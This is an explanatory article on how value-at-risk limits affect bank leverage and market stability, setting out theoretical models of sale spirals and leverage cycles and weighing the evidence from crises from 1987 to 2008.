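The first term is the volatility from outside shocks. Inside the brackets, σ reflects the gains and losses in the banks' capital as the price moves, and V × dσ/dV reflects the resulting changes in expected volatility. The variable x compares the size of the value investors with that of the banks, so it rises as the banks lose capital. The solution is:

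σ(V) = ησ_z × x × exp(−x) × Ei(x)

Ei(x) is the exponential integral, the integral of eᵗ/t from minus infinity to x. Danielsson and colleagues set α at 5 and δ at 0.5, so x is 12.5/V. The table gives the volatility for several levels of bank capital. The last two columns follow from the banks' limit and are scaled so that their values at a capital of 25 equal 100.

| Bank capital V | x | Volatility | Leverage (index) | Risky assets held (index) |
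|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 6% | 100 | 100 |
| 12.5 | 1.00 | 28% | 20 | 10 |
| 9.3 | 1.35 | 40% | 14 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 2.98 | 59% | 9 | 1.6 |

Well-capitalised banks keep market volatility well below the 40% it would be without them, while banks with little capital raise it above that level. The change is abrupt. When capital halves from 25 to 12.5, leverage also falls by four-fifths, so the banks' risky assets fall by 90%. Volatility peaks at about 59% when capital is near 4. Below that, it drops back towards 40% because the banks become too small to move the market.

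The switch from calming to amplifying depends on how the price responds to bank capital. In the model the market clears when

ln P = z + Vσ/(αδ)

so the banks' buying keeps the price above the value investors' own valuation, by an amount that depends on V multiplied by σ. Good news raises the banks' capital and lowers volatility. If capital is below 9.3, the rise in V has the greater effect, and the price rises by more than the news alone would justify. If capital is above 9.3, the fall in σ has the greater effect, and the price rises by less. Bad news works the same way in reverse.

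Danielsson and colleagues attribute the calm to banks with plenty of capital absorbing risk. In the equations, the calm also depends on value investors trading more heavily against mispricing when volatility is low, an effect that comes from the σ² in the investors' demand. The 2012 paper says it uses this form to make the model solvable. If the value investors' response to the price did not depend on volatility, the banks would add to volatility at every level of capital. The amplification at low capital is therefore a more robust result than the calm.

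The percentages are only illustrative. At a capital of about 34, the formula gives a volatility of zero, which no real market has. Danielsson and colleagues chose the model's parameters to roughly resemble fairly risky shares, rather than estimating them from data. They report that almost any other parameters would produce curves of the same shape.

### Why demand can slope upward

Buyers normally want more of an asset when its price falls, which limits the fall, but the banks in the model can want less. In the earlier example, a bank holds 200 million units of an asset priced at $1. When the price falls to $0.99, the bank's limit lets it hold only $160m of the asset, or about 162 million units. Its demand curve slopes upward because it wants less at the lower price.

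The bank's view of the asset has not worsened. If capital and volatility stayed the same, it would buy at least as much at a lower price. But the lower price also reduces its capital and raises volatility, and both tighten the limit. In the model, these effects are strong enough to make a bank with little capital sell as the price falls, while well-capitalised banks buy.

Danielsson and colleagues simulated an asset's price with and without the banks, using the same outside shocks in both cases. With the banks, the price rose much further and then crashed further. They also simulated two risky assets whose outside shocks were unrelated. After one asset fell sharply, the correlation between them jumped and the other fell too, because banks short of capital sell whatever they hold. Diversifying across unrelated assets therefore protects a bank less in a crisis than its model would predict from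 calm years.

### Other models of the same limit

The 59% figure compares a market with weak banks to a market with no banks. It does not show what would happen if the same banks had no VaR limit. The model cannot be used to find out, because a risk-neutral bank without a limit would have no reason to stop buying.

An earlier paper, *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004), simulated a market with and without the limit. The simulated traders estimated risk from past prices, as most banks do. Under the limit, prices and liquidity (how much investors can trade without moving the price) were lower and volatility was higher, especially in crises. This is more direct evidence against the limit, although it still comes from a simulation.

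*Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017) also found such spirals in an agent-based model, which simulates many separate traders. These "VaR cycles" begin when enough traders reach their limits at once and have to sell. The cycles were more common when traders measured volatility over a short recent period or used a less extreme threshold for VaR. The way a bank calculates its VaR can therefore affect the stability of the market as well as the accuracy of the figure.

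VaR limits do not necessarily make markets more volatile. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, modelled banks that anticipate changes in investment opportunities and in their own limits. In this model, VaR limits could raise or lower share volatility, and banks might even increase their exposure when volatility was high.

The effects may also reach borrowers outside financial markets. Samiri (2024), in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, modelled a whole economy in which banks follow a VaR rule. The rule made loans more expensive by a margin that varied over the business cycle, which amplified the effects of real shocks such as changes in productivity. But bank leverage could rise or fall, depending on how a shock affected expected defaults, the demand for credit and the banks' own balance sheets.

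### The critique of Basel II

Daníelsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Basel II draft in their 2001 response. They objected that banks' models treat market risk as if, like the weather, it were unaffected by forecasts. When many banks trade on similar forecasts of volatility, they change the volatility they are trying to predict.

Daníelsson and colleagues accepted that this makes little difference on ordinary days. Investors differ in their positions and in their tolerance for risk, so their trades largely cancel out. In a crisis, those who use similar models may try to protect themselves in the same way at the same time. The data a bank used to estimate its model then become useless, because they describe a market in which people behaved differently. Daníelsson and colleagues thought that rules encouraging every bank to use similar methods would make this worse. They cited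 the crash of 1987 and the dollar's fall against the yen in 1998 as cases where similar strategies had deepened a crisis.

They also argued that without regulation, institutions with a greater appetite for risk might buy when banks had to sell, which would support the price. A VaR limit restricts these institutions most, so the market loses its most likely buyers during a sell-off. They concluded that VaR regulation could cause a market to collapse when it would otherwise have survived.

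More disclosure, the usual remedy, may not be a reliable fix either. A regulator that knows banks' combined positions can set better requirements or lend to the market early in a crisis. If it publishes those positions, however, all the banks have the same information. This may prevent a crisis that ignorance would have caused, but it can also make banks react more alike and deepen a crisis that does occur.

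In a column for the policy website VoxEU, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand later argued, as Borio had, that the belief that safe banks make a safe system is vulnerable to the fallacy of composition. At the end of the spiral, Banks A and B each have capital of exactly 5% of their assets and satisfy their limits, so a supervisor who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Yet following the rule has reduced their combined capital from $18m after the default to about $14.6m.

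The VoxEU column goes further, claiming that individually optimal risk management makes systemic crises "sharper, larger, and more costly". The models support "sharper" and "larger" under the conditions they describe. They offer much less support for "more costly", because measuring the cost would require knowing what people lose in a crisis and what they would have lost if banks had been free to take more risk beforehand.

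The 2001 response based its claim about VaR regulation on two theoretical models that were new at the time, and used both as evidence of harm. But *What happens when you regulate risk* (Zigrand and Danielsson, 2001), the discussion-paper version of one of them, also reports that VaR limits make one form of systemic crisis less likely.

### Limits that make a crash less likely

Daníelsson and Zigrand developed that result in *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (2007; journal version 2008). They objected that many earlier models imposed a VaR limit on a market that already worked perfectly. Any limit can only harm such a market, so these models could not test whether regulation was worthwhile. Their own model starts with a problem for regulation to solve.

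Financial institutions in the model differ in their tolerance for risk. The bolder ones borrow from the more cautious ones to buy shares in firms. Later, all the firms may suddenly need cash to continue production. If so, they ask each shareholder to lend in proportion to its shares. If the shareholders together provide enough, production continues and the loans are repaid with interest. If the shortfall is too large, production collapses and everyone is worse off.

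An institution that has spent its cash on shares cannot contribute. Each institution is too small to affect whether the firms raise enough in total, so it has little reason to keep cash for the purpose and free-rides on the others. An earlier version, *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2006), adds that even a large institution would keep too little cash, because most of the benefit would go to the rest of society.

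Suppose two institutions each start with $100m of shares and $15m of cash, and the firms may ask shareholders for $10m per $100m of shares. Both institutions could pay. But if the bolder one buys another $60m of shares from the cautious one, it spends its $15m and borrows $45m, so it has no cash when the firms ask it for $16m. The cautious institution has plenty of cash, but the firms ask it for only $4m. The firms therefore receive $4m of the $20m they need, although the two institutions had $30m of cash between them. Now suppose a VaR limit stops the bolder institution at $110m of shares. It keeps $5m of cash, and the firms raise $14m, which makes them much more likely to survive.

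This simple example ignores institutions that have no limit, such as hedge funds, which buy some of the shares that regulated institutions can no longer hold. Daníelsson and Zigrand found that these purchases don't move the danger to the unregulated institutions, because the limit lowers the price of risky assets. Unregulated institutions therefore pay less for their larger holdings and keep more in safe assets. Under the assumptions of the model, chiefly that all institutions start with the same assets, a tighter limit reduces the probability of a crash or leaves it unchanged.

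The same limit has drawbacks in normal times. In this model, an institution acts on its own risk aversion or on a level set by the limit, whichever is higher. That level is the same for everyone, so institutions with very different attitudes to risk behave alike once their limits bind. The less risk-averse ones cannot buy more, so shares must go to more cautious buyers, who want a larger discount. A given sale therefore moves prices further, so liquidity is lower and volatility is higher. Prices of assets with unrelated payoffs begin to move together. Large sales also lower prices more than equally large purchases raise them.

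If the limit covers every institution, there may be no price at which the market clears. Suppose 100 institutions can each bear $10m of VaR, but the risky assets they must hold carry a total VaR of $1.1bn. They can hold only $1bn of it, and a lower price won't attract a buyer for the rest because it doesn't give anyone more room under the limit. Daníelsson and Zigrand conclude that if the limits are very strict, regulators need to exempt some institutions.

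### How both results can hold

The same VaR limit can reduce systemic risk before a shock and amplify a market fall after it. In Daníelsson and Zigrand's model, the crash happens because bold institutions borrowed too much before the shock, and a limit helps by restricting that borrowing. In the sale spiral, the limit does harm after the shock by forcing banks to sell together. Daníelsson and Zigrand's model itself includes a similar trade-off, since a tighter limit makes a crash less likely but prices more volatile.

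Neither model shows which effect is larger in practice. In Daníelsson and Zigrand's model, institutions trade only once, before the firms ask for cash, so repeated forced selling cannot use up their capital and cause the crash that the limit was meant to prevent. The model with risk-neutral banks has repeated trading, but it has no free-riding and no collapse of production that a limit could prevent.

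Daníelsson and Zigrand show that the best limit is probably somewhere between no limit and the strictest possible one. If a crash would be bad enough, tightening a loose limit helps, because the lower chance of a crash outweighs the harm the limit does in normal times. Once that chance is close to zero, further tightening only does harm. It also matters which institutions the limit covers. Regulating only the cautious ones does less to prevent a crash, because the bolder ones do most of the free-riding. But the bolder institutions are also the most willing to buy during a fire sale, and a limit that restrains their borrowing before a crisis can prevent them from buying once it begins.

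## Why measured risk is low before a crisis

The sale spiral does most damage when banks have borrowed heavily, and a VaR limit lets them borrow most when markets are calm. Suppose a bank keeps its VaR equal to its capital. Its leverage is then:

leverage = assets / capital = 1 / (VaR per dollar of assets)

A VaR of 5% of assets allows leverage of 20, and a VaR of 2.5% allows leverage of 40. A bank with $10m of capital can therefore expand from $200m of assets to $400m without raising capital or breaching its limit, only because prices have moved less lately.

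Rising prices add to the effect by running the sale spiral in reverse. If the bank's $200m of assets rise in price by 1% and its VaR stays at 5%, it can buy another $38m of assets. When many banks do this, their buying raises prices again. Economists call such leverage procyclical because it rises in good times and falls in bad times, which amplifies both.

The extra debt makes the next fall much worse. At leverage of 40, a 1% fall in price costs the bank $4m. If its VaR also goes back to 5%, the remaining $6m of capital supports only $120m of assets, and the bank has to sell $276m.

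### Perceived and actual risk

A bank's perceived risk is its estimate from past prices, while its actual risk is its chance of future losses. If the bank estimates a VaR of 2.5% after a period of calm prices when the true figure is still 5%, it will choose leverage of 40 and believe it has a 1% chance of losing all its capital. If returns are normally distributed, the actual chance is about 12%.

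Part of the error comes from delay. Suppose a bank estimates volatility from the last 250 trading days, roughly the minimum under the 1996 rules. Daily volatility is 1% for a year, jumps to 3% for fifty days and then returns to 1%. Ten days into the turbulence, the bank's estimate is only 1.15%. It reaches 1.61% on the last turbulent day and stays there for another 200 trading days, although the market is calm again. Because the estimate lags behind actual volatility, the limit is too loose early in the crisis, when the bank should be selling, and too tight after the worst is over, when it could safely buy.

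Updating VaR estimates faster would shorten the delay, but past prices also contain little information about the risk from banks' own debts. The danger of forced sales grows as banks borrow, but it hardly affects prices until somebody has to sell. A VaR figure can therefore be accurate for an ordinary day and still leave out this danger, so actual risk can rise while perceived risk falls.

### What Wall Street banks did

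Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, compared how leverage changed with balance sheet size across parts of the US economy. A household that does nothing when its house gains value becomes less leveraged. If it owns a $100,000 house with a $90,000 mortgage, its leverage is 10, and if the house's value rises to $110,000, its leverage falls to 5.5. US households as a whole followed this pattern from 1963 to 2006. Commercial banks tended to keep leverage constant. Among securities brokers and dealers, which included the big investment banks, leverage rose when assets grew and fell when they shrank.

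Adrian and Shin then examined quarterly filings from Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The filings start between 1991 and 1999, depending on the bank, and end in early 2008. These banks valued most of their assets at market prices, so gains and losses reached their capital quickly. They responded to these mainly through repos, in which a bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards, in effect borrowing against them. Changes in dealers' repos helped forecast changes in the VIX, an index of the stock-market volatility implied by option prices. The repo changes mainly forecast the gap between implied and actual volatility, which measures what investors pay for protection, rather than how much share prices later moved.

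To test whether VaR could explain this behaviour, Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, added the VaR figures disclosed by the same five firms and by JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America. From 2001 to the start of 2007, these banks' VaR per dollar of assets stayed within a narrow band and showed no sign of the coming crisis. It later rose by more than five pre-crisis standard deviations, but did not peak until June 2009, nine months after Lehman failed. The volatility implied by options on the banks' shares peaked six months before VaR did.

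Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the banks' average leverage fell by more than five pre-crisis standard deviations, while the ratio of VaR to capital barely changed. This is consistent with banks cutting their assets to keep VaR in line with capital. Across the broker-dealer sector, debt rose and fell almost dollar for dollar with assets, while capital hardly changed.

The evidence that banks followed the VaR rule is stronger for the bust than for the boom. Average leverage rose only slightly before March 2008. If banks followed the rule exactly, a 1% fall in VaR per dollar of assets would raise leverage by 1%. For the five investment banks, Adrian and Shin estimated a rise of 0.38% to 0.48%. At that rate, halving VaR from 5% to 2.5% of assets would raise leverage from 20 to between about 26 and 28, rather than to 40. Leverage came close to moving one for one with VaR only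 during the crisis, from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009.

Some of the relationship may also be arithmetic, because total assets appear in both ratios. If a bank's assets doubled while its reported VaR and capital stayed the same, its leverage would double and its VaR per dollar would halve.

The result also depends on the measure of leverage. Adrian and Shin divided total assets by book capital, the value of the bank's assets minus its debts. When leverage was calculated with the bank's stock-market value instead, it moved the other way and rose in the bust, because share prices collapsed. They preferred book capital because they wanted to explain how much banks lend, for which the size of the balance sheet matters more than the share price.

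### A leverage cycle without an outside shock

A boom and bust in the data could always have an outside cause, such as falling house prices. Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, used a simulation to find out whether a VaR limit could produce one by itself. In each period, their bank updates its estimate of risk and sets its leverage by two rules:

new variance = (1 − δ) × old variance + δ × (latest price change)²

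target leverage = α / measured volatility

Measured volatility is the square root of the variance. A high δ means a short memory, and a high α means more leverage for the same measured risk. The bank then borrows to buy shares, or sells shares to repay debt, until its leverage reaches the target. In the full model, the bank trades three stocks with a debt-free investor whose choices are partly random.

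Aymanns and Farmer ran the model twice from the same starting point. Share prices moved modestly when the bank left its leverage alone, but when it followed the VaR rule, they repeatedly rose slowly and then collapsed suddenly, with measured risk at its lowest just before each crash.

The full model includes random dividends and random trading, so Aymanns and Farmer also built a version with no randomness, and the cycles continued. In this version, one bank with fixed capital owns the only asset, so the asset's price is proportional to the bank's leverage. The table applies their equations from a point late in a boom, with δ at 0.1. In the period before the table begins, measured volatility fell from 3.16% to 3%, and the bank's extra buying raised the price by about 5%.

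| Period | Measured volatility | Price | Price change in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 100 | −9% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 91 | −24% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 69 | −55% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 31 | −64% |
| 4 | 26.6% | 11 | −35% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 7 | −1% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 7 | +5% |

The bank's own buying sets off the crash. A 5% price rise is large compared with a measured volatility of 3%, and the estimate treats rises and falls alike, so measured volatility goes up. The bank then has to sell to reduce its leverage, which lowers the price by 9% and raises the estimate again. By period 6 measured volatility is 41%, but the crash is over and the price is about to start a long recovery, rising at first by about 5% a period.

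A 93% crash is an artefact of assuming that one bank owns everything in the market and never loses capital. But when Aymanns and Farmer let the bank's capital vary and added a second investor, the model still produced slow booms and sudden crashes without any randomness.

Whether the cycle starts depends mainly on α and δ. With α below about 0.15 and a fairly long memory, small random fluctuations replaced the cycles. A 99% VaR limit with normal returns implies an α of about 0.4, well above this range. A bank that assumed the fattest possible tails for a given volatility would choose an α of about 0.14. Lengthening the memory made the market more stable only up to a point. Very long memories made it less stable again, and Aymanns and Farmer could not fully explain why.

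They also tested a rule under which leverage rose with measured risk instead of falling. The bank could then carry more leverage before the market became unstable, but the market still became unstable at high enough leverage.

Aymanns and Farmer call their model "completely qualitative", and it assumes that the bank can always find willing lenders. They don't conclude that banks would do better without risk management. They expect limits on expected shortfall to cause similar cycles, since banks would estimate it from the same past prices. Expected shortfall may therefore measure extreme losses better without making leverage any less procyclical.

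In Danielsson and colleagues' equilibrium model, banks anticipate volatility correctly, so they do not overshoot in this way. Their limits can still amplify a shock, but the repeated cycle in Aymanns and Farmer's model arises because its banks learn about risk from the past.

### Memory and chaotic leverage

Later models let banks trade and revise their view of risk at different speeds. *When Panic Makes You Blind* (Mazzarisi, Lillo and Marmi, 2018) models banks that rebalance often to stay at their target leverage but update the target less often. If the banks' memory of past risk is long enough, leverage settles at a steady level. Below one threshold of memory, leverage starts to cycle, and below a lower one it becomes chaotic, which means that it moves irregularly without any random input and that tiny initial differences grow large.

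An individual bank might prefer recent data because they reveal a change in conditions sooner, but if every bank uses recent data, their responses are larger and the market becomes less stable.

*Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* (Ioffredi, Marmi and Tanzi, 2026) extended the analysis to banks of different sizes with different memories. Two banks with the same memory ended up with the same leverage in every period, whatever their sizes. When one bank was far larger than the other, its memory determined whether the small bank's leverage was regular or irregular. A large bank with a short memory could therefore destabilize a small bank's leverage even if the small bank had a long memory.

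These results are for a single asset, with each bank's share of the market fixed and no random disturbances. They also depend on how much outside factors move the price. When Ioffredi and colleagues made those movements about ten times larger, leverage settled at a steady level however long the memory was.

Lillo, Livieri and colleagues (2021) made the only attempt to find such chaos in real banks, in *Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks*. They collected 59 quarters of leverage data, from 2001 to 2014, for 5,031 US commercial banks and savings institutions, and trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate each bank's parameters. About 12% of banks had parameters for which the model can be chaotic. A separate test that did not assume the model classified about 23% of banks as chaotic, 12% as periodic and 64% as random. The two methods agreed only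 loosely. The test found chaos in a third of the banks that the network had placed in the chaotic range, and in 17% of the others.

Both methods found chaos more often in large banks, which matters because large banks move prices most. But 59 observations are very few for telling chaos from noise. The first method also assumes that the VaR model is correct, so its results can't be evidence that VaR limits caused the pattern.

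### Booms without a VaR rule

Leverage can rise in a boom without any VaR limit. A lender who advances $95 against $100 of securities allows leverage of 20, and one who advances $97.50 allows 40. If lenders advance more against the same securities in calm markets and less in a crisis, the borrower's leverage will move just as it would under a VaR rule. Optimism and cheap credit can also raise borrowing in good times. The brokers and dealers in Adrian and Shin's first paper had procyclical leverage in data that begin in 1963, three decades before banks adopted VaR. Those data are pooled over the whole period, so they do not show whether the pattern became stronger after banks adopted VaR.

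Adrian and Shin's own explanation in the 2014 paper is based on the behavior of lenders, not regulators. In their model, a bank can buy good assets or worse ones that lose money on average but have a small chance of a very high return. Because the bank's owners have limited liability, the worse assets become more attractive to them as the bank borrows more. Lenders therefore stop lending at the point where the bank would switch to the worse assets. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme outcomes, this keeps the bank's probability of failure the same in booms and busts, as a VaR rule does.

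The timing in 2008 fits this explanation at least as well as the regulatory one. The sharp fall in leverage was over by the end of the year, when implied volatility peaked, but the banks' reported VaR kept rising until the following June. Lenders who watched the market would have reacted sooner than banks that waited for their own VaR models.

Some kind of limit still seems necessary to explain the bust. Adrian and Shin point out that investors with logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, would increase their leverage in a crisis because expected returns are then high, but the banks reduced theirs. Pessimism might also explain this, but it would have to outweigh the attraction of much cheaper assets.

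Risk-based limits also have benefits, whoever imposes them. In *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability*, Adrian and Boyarchenko (2014) modeled a whole economy with these limits and compared it with one in which leverage is constant. With the limits, consumption grew faster and fluctuated less in normal times, but the economy became exposed to systemic crises.

Aymanns and Farmer think that banks would probably control their VaR even if no regulator required it. If so, a rule mainly changes how banks calculate VaR, and the 1996 rule could have both helped and harmed stability. It required at least a year of data, whereas the bank in Aymanns and Farmer's model, whose memory is similar to that of the RiskMetrics method, gives 90% of the weight to its last 22 observations. A longer memory makes leverage steadier in most of these models. But a common minimum may also make banks'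 memories more alike, and in Ioffredi and colleagues' model, banks with the same memory expand and contract together.

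## How much of past crises value-at-risk limits explain

In models, VaR limits can worsen a market fall, but it is harder to show that they did so in a real crisis. That requires evidence that the sellers were under a VaR limit, that the limit made them sell, and that other pressures, such as lenders demanding repayment, were too weak to explain the sales. Hardly any episode can be shown to meet all these conditions, partly because outsiders can rarely see what each bank held from day to day.

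### Portfolio insurance in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Banks did not yet use VaR, but many pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that imitates a put option by selling shares as the market falls.

Suppose a fund wants to protect $100m of shares against a fall below $90m over the next year. If share volatility is 15% a year and interest rates are zero, the standard option formula implies holding about $78m in shares and the rest in cash. After a sudden 10% fall in the market, the fund's shares are worth about $70m, but the formula implies holding only $48m. The fund therefore has to sell about $23m of shares, and it would have to sell more if the market fell further.

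The strategy depended on futures markets working continuously. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that these markets stopped working properly because institutions were all trying to make the same trade. They describe this feedback as the core of the widely accepted account of the crash, which Gennotte and Leland set out in 1990.

The episode is good evidence that investors who follow similar selling rules can deepen a market fall. But these investors chose their strategy freely and no capital rule was involved, so a crash with this pattern is not by itself evidence against VaR.

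### Russia and Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

On 17 August 1998, less than a year after the 1996 market-risk rule came into force, Russia floated the rouble and suspended payments on part of its debt. Rouble securities were a negligible part of global portfolios, yet major share indices fell by 20% to 40% between mid-July and early October, and many borrowers could not raise money at any price. The IMF (1999) observed that the turbulence seemed out of proportion to the events that triggered it.

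The best-known casualty was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a US hedge fund that had bet on calmer markets and narrower gaps between bond yields. According to *Turmoil in asset markets*, a chapter in an annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), LTCM held more than $125bn of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. By the end of August it had lost 52%. On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put $3.6bn into the fund because they feared what a disorderly failure would do to markets.

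LTCM was not a bank, so the Basel rules did not apply to it. It came under pressure from its own losses and from lenders' margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral. Other institutions held similar positions, and the fear that they would unwind them in already strained markets was one reason for the rescue. The IMF described internationally active financial institutions as reassessing risk wholesale and rapidly cutting their leverage. That description covers banks but does not show that VaR limits made them sell.

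Central banks did consider whether risk models had made banks sell. The BIS thought that systems for controlling market risk may have added to the strain, since they imply that investors should sell in a falling market. The Committee on the Global Financial System's *A Review of Financial Market Events in Autumn 1998* (1999), which central banks based partly on interviews with traders, identified several mechanisms:

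- Lenders assessed their borrowers badly and allowed them too much leverage.
- Risk managers ignored the effect that poor liquidity could have on prices.
- Nobody knew how large the market's combined positions were.
- Firms copied one another's trading and risk-management strategies.

The second and fourth points resemble the critics' argument about VaR but are only part of the explanation. The review also found that healthy commercial banks limited the damage to industrial economies, because these banks could lend when markets dried up.

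Avinash Persaud, who was then at JPMorgan, offers more direct evidence about sellers' motives. In *Will Basel II Help Prevent Crises or Worsen Them?* (Finance & Development, 2008), he recalls talking to sellers in Singapore in May 1998, during the Asian crisis. They sold because their risk models showed too much risk, because prices had reached a stop-loss level (a price at which they had committed to sell), or because a credit rating had fallen too low. They had not become much more pessimistic about the long-run value of their assets. Investors in London told him much the same. He wrote this ten years later, and only the first reason involves risk models.

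### The dollar's fall against the yen

Daníelsson and colleagues report that the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 on 7 and 8 October 1998. The BIS's *Developments in foreign exchange markets* reports a fall of more than 13%, to 117 yen. The BIS later described the fall as the sharpest move in a major exchange rate since 1974, with no apparent trigger, according to Euromoney's *BIS reports on carry trades*.

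Many investors had borrowed yen at very low interest rates to buy dollar assets, which is known as a carry trade. A fund with $10m of its own might borrow ¥11.8bn, worth $90m at 131 yen to the dollar, and hold $100m of dollar assets. If the dollar fell to 112 yen, the fund would need about $105m to repay the loan, so it would be insolvent even though its assets had kept their dollar value. To limit such losses, investors bought yen to repay their loans, which pushed the dollar down further.

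The sellers the BIS identified were mainly hedge funds. The BIS estimated that Tiger Management's Jaguar Fund lost about 12% in a couple of days. Market observers thought Tiger had begun to unwind a $35bn position in September. Liquidity was so poor that some dealers refused to quote a price for more than $1m, according to *'Once-in-a-Generation' Yen Volatility in 1998*.

Daníelsson and colleagues use the episode to criticise VaR regulation and note that banks had made the same trade. But they attribute the fall to stop-loss orders and investors unwinding option hedges, not to VaR limits. The BIS found the hedge-fund explanation plausible but said proving it would require detailed data on positions. The episode shows the danger of crowded, leveraged trades but provides almost no evidence about bank VaR limits.

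### Japanese government bonds in 2003

Japan offers a clearer case. GlobalCapital's *The Impact Of Risk Management On The Recent Market Volatility* describes how a rise in volatility can push a bank over a rigid VaR limit even if its portfolio has not changed. It adds that most Japanese deposit-taking institutions were thought to rely on VaR as their main measure of risk.

In June 2003 the yield on ten-year Japanese government bonds was about 0.4%, then a record low. By early September it had risen to about 1.6%, which cut the price of such a bond by roughly a tenth. The first losses came with higher volatility, which raised banks' VaR, and the banks sold bonds to get back under their limits. The episode became known in Japan as the "VaR shock".

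Here the sellers were banks, and their value-at-risk limits gave them a specific reason to sell. Better economic news was also pushing yields up, so the limits explain only part of the rise. The sell-off did not turn into a banking crisis.

### How often losses exceeded VaR in 2007 and 2008

A bank with an accurate 99% VaR should have about 0.6 exceptions a quarter. At 95%, the level most US banks used in their public reports, it should have about three. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, gives the actual figures for the third quarter of 2007, when the crisis began.

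| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions in the quarter | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, when ten would have been enough for the red zone. Lehman's three were what an accurate model would produce, yet Lehman failed a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, also in Risk, concluded that exceptions could not predict which banks would get into trouble. Exceptions show how often a model is wrong about a single day, but not how much a bank could lose over several months or whether it will be able to borrow next week.

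The same models had been too cautious before the crisis. UBS had no exceptions between 1999 and 2006, though an accurate model would have produced about 20. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found a similar pattern in confidential daily data from five large US banks. Until June 2007, the banks' VaRs were on average about twice the loss that marked the worst 1% of days, partly because trading results included fees and interest, which VaR leaves out. After June 2007, every bank had significantly more exceptions than it should have, and they came in clusters.

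During the boom, banks overestimated their risk on ordinary days but still failed to anticipate the later losses. This complicates the criticism that they measured too little risk.

### Trading losses and the capital held for them

UBS lost $19bn on mortgage-backed securities in 2007, according to *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009). UBS's *Annual Report 2008* shows a further net loss of 20.9bn Swiss francs, mainly from fixed-income trading. With a multiplier of 3, the 1996 formula would have required enough capital to cover the $19bn loss only if UBS's average ten-day VaR had been above $6bn, many times what large banks were reporting. The Basel Committee later acknowledged that most banks' trading-book losses had been significantly higher than the minimum capital required for market risk.

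Much of UBS's loss came from the safest layers, or tranches, of securities backed by risky mortgages. Rating agencies had given them AAA ratings, so UBS's VaR model treated them like ordinary AAA corporate bonds. But Jorion compares owning them to selling put options with strike prices far below the market price, because they earned a steady return while house prices rose but lost heavily once house prices fell far enough. Their past prices did not reflect this risk because they came from a period of rising house prices.

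This is an example of large losses that a VaR measure does not capture, but it does not show that the VaR limit led UBS to buy the securities. UBS had enough reason to buy them without the limit, because they looked riskless and paid more than banks' usual borrowing rate. JPMorgan's change of model in 2012 is better evidence that a bank will act to get around a limit.

### Forced selling in 2008

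O'Brien and Szerszen's data also help test the sale spiral, in which losses and rising VaR both force banks to sell. If rising VaR was an important cause of such sales, it should have risen quickly when markets fell, but it did not. Three-quarters or more of the variation in the banks' daily trading results came from swings that lasted less than a quarter, whereas VaR varied mostly over longer periods. Banks estimated risk from one to five years of past prices and updated those prices with an average delay of about a month. At two of the five banks, VaR rose very slowly throughout the crisis despite continuing large losses.

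The banks' VaRs did rise together, as the critics would expect. O'Brien and Szerszen think this happened mainly because all the VaRs adjusted slowly, rather than because they responded immediately to the same market shocks. Campbell, in *The risk of value-at-risk*, similarly found that the VaR reported by most large banks rose fastest in the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman failed.

In the earlier example of the spiral, a bank sells $38m of assets because it has lost capital and another $27m because its VaR has risen. The evidence suggests that sales of the second kind were small at first and came late, at least for limits on a whole bank. Limits on individual trading desks may have responded faster, but there are no comparable data on them.

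A value-at-risk model that reacted faster would have served each bank better. O'Brien and Szerszen tested one that gives more weight to recent trading results. It produced fewer exceptions in the crisis, and they did not cluster, though the model overreacted to large one-day losses. If every bank had used such a model, their limits would also have tightened sooner, leading them to sell when markets were least able to absorb the sales.

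Banks reduced their balance sheets, and Adrian and Shin's data on late 2008 fit what banks under a VaR limit would do. But lenders were also withdrawing from the same banks, and a bank that cannot renew its short-term debt has to sell assets whatever its VaR. Bear Stearns and Lehman both lost short-term funding within days. VaR limits on trading cannot explain the failure of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that did little trading and suffered a run in September 2007 after the markets it borrowed from closed.

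### Basel II and the 1996 rule

The timing weakens the claim that Basel II caused the crisis. When the crisis began in the summer of 2007, most banks were still under the 1988 rule for loans and the 1996 rule for trading. The main exceptions were the large US investment banks, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had allowed since 2004 to calculate capital with their own models, in a way similar to Basel II. In June 2008, Finance & Development reported that most of Europe had by then implemented Basel II and that the United States planned to do so in 2009.

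In the same magazine, Jesús Saurina, then head of financial stability at Spain's central bank, defended Basel II against the charge that it would amplify booms and busts, arguing that this would happen only if every step in a causal chain occurred.

- Capital requirements would have to rise in bad times and fall in good ones. Saurina accepted that they would do so to some extent, but Basel II told banks to rate borrowers over a long horizon. If banks averaged the probability of default over a whole business cycle, requirements would vary almost five times less than with estimates for the coming year.
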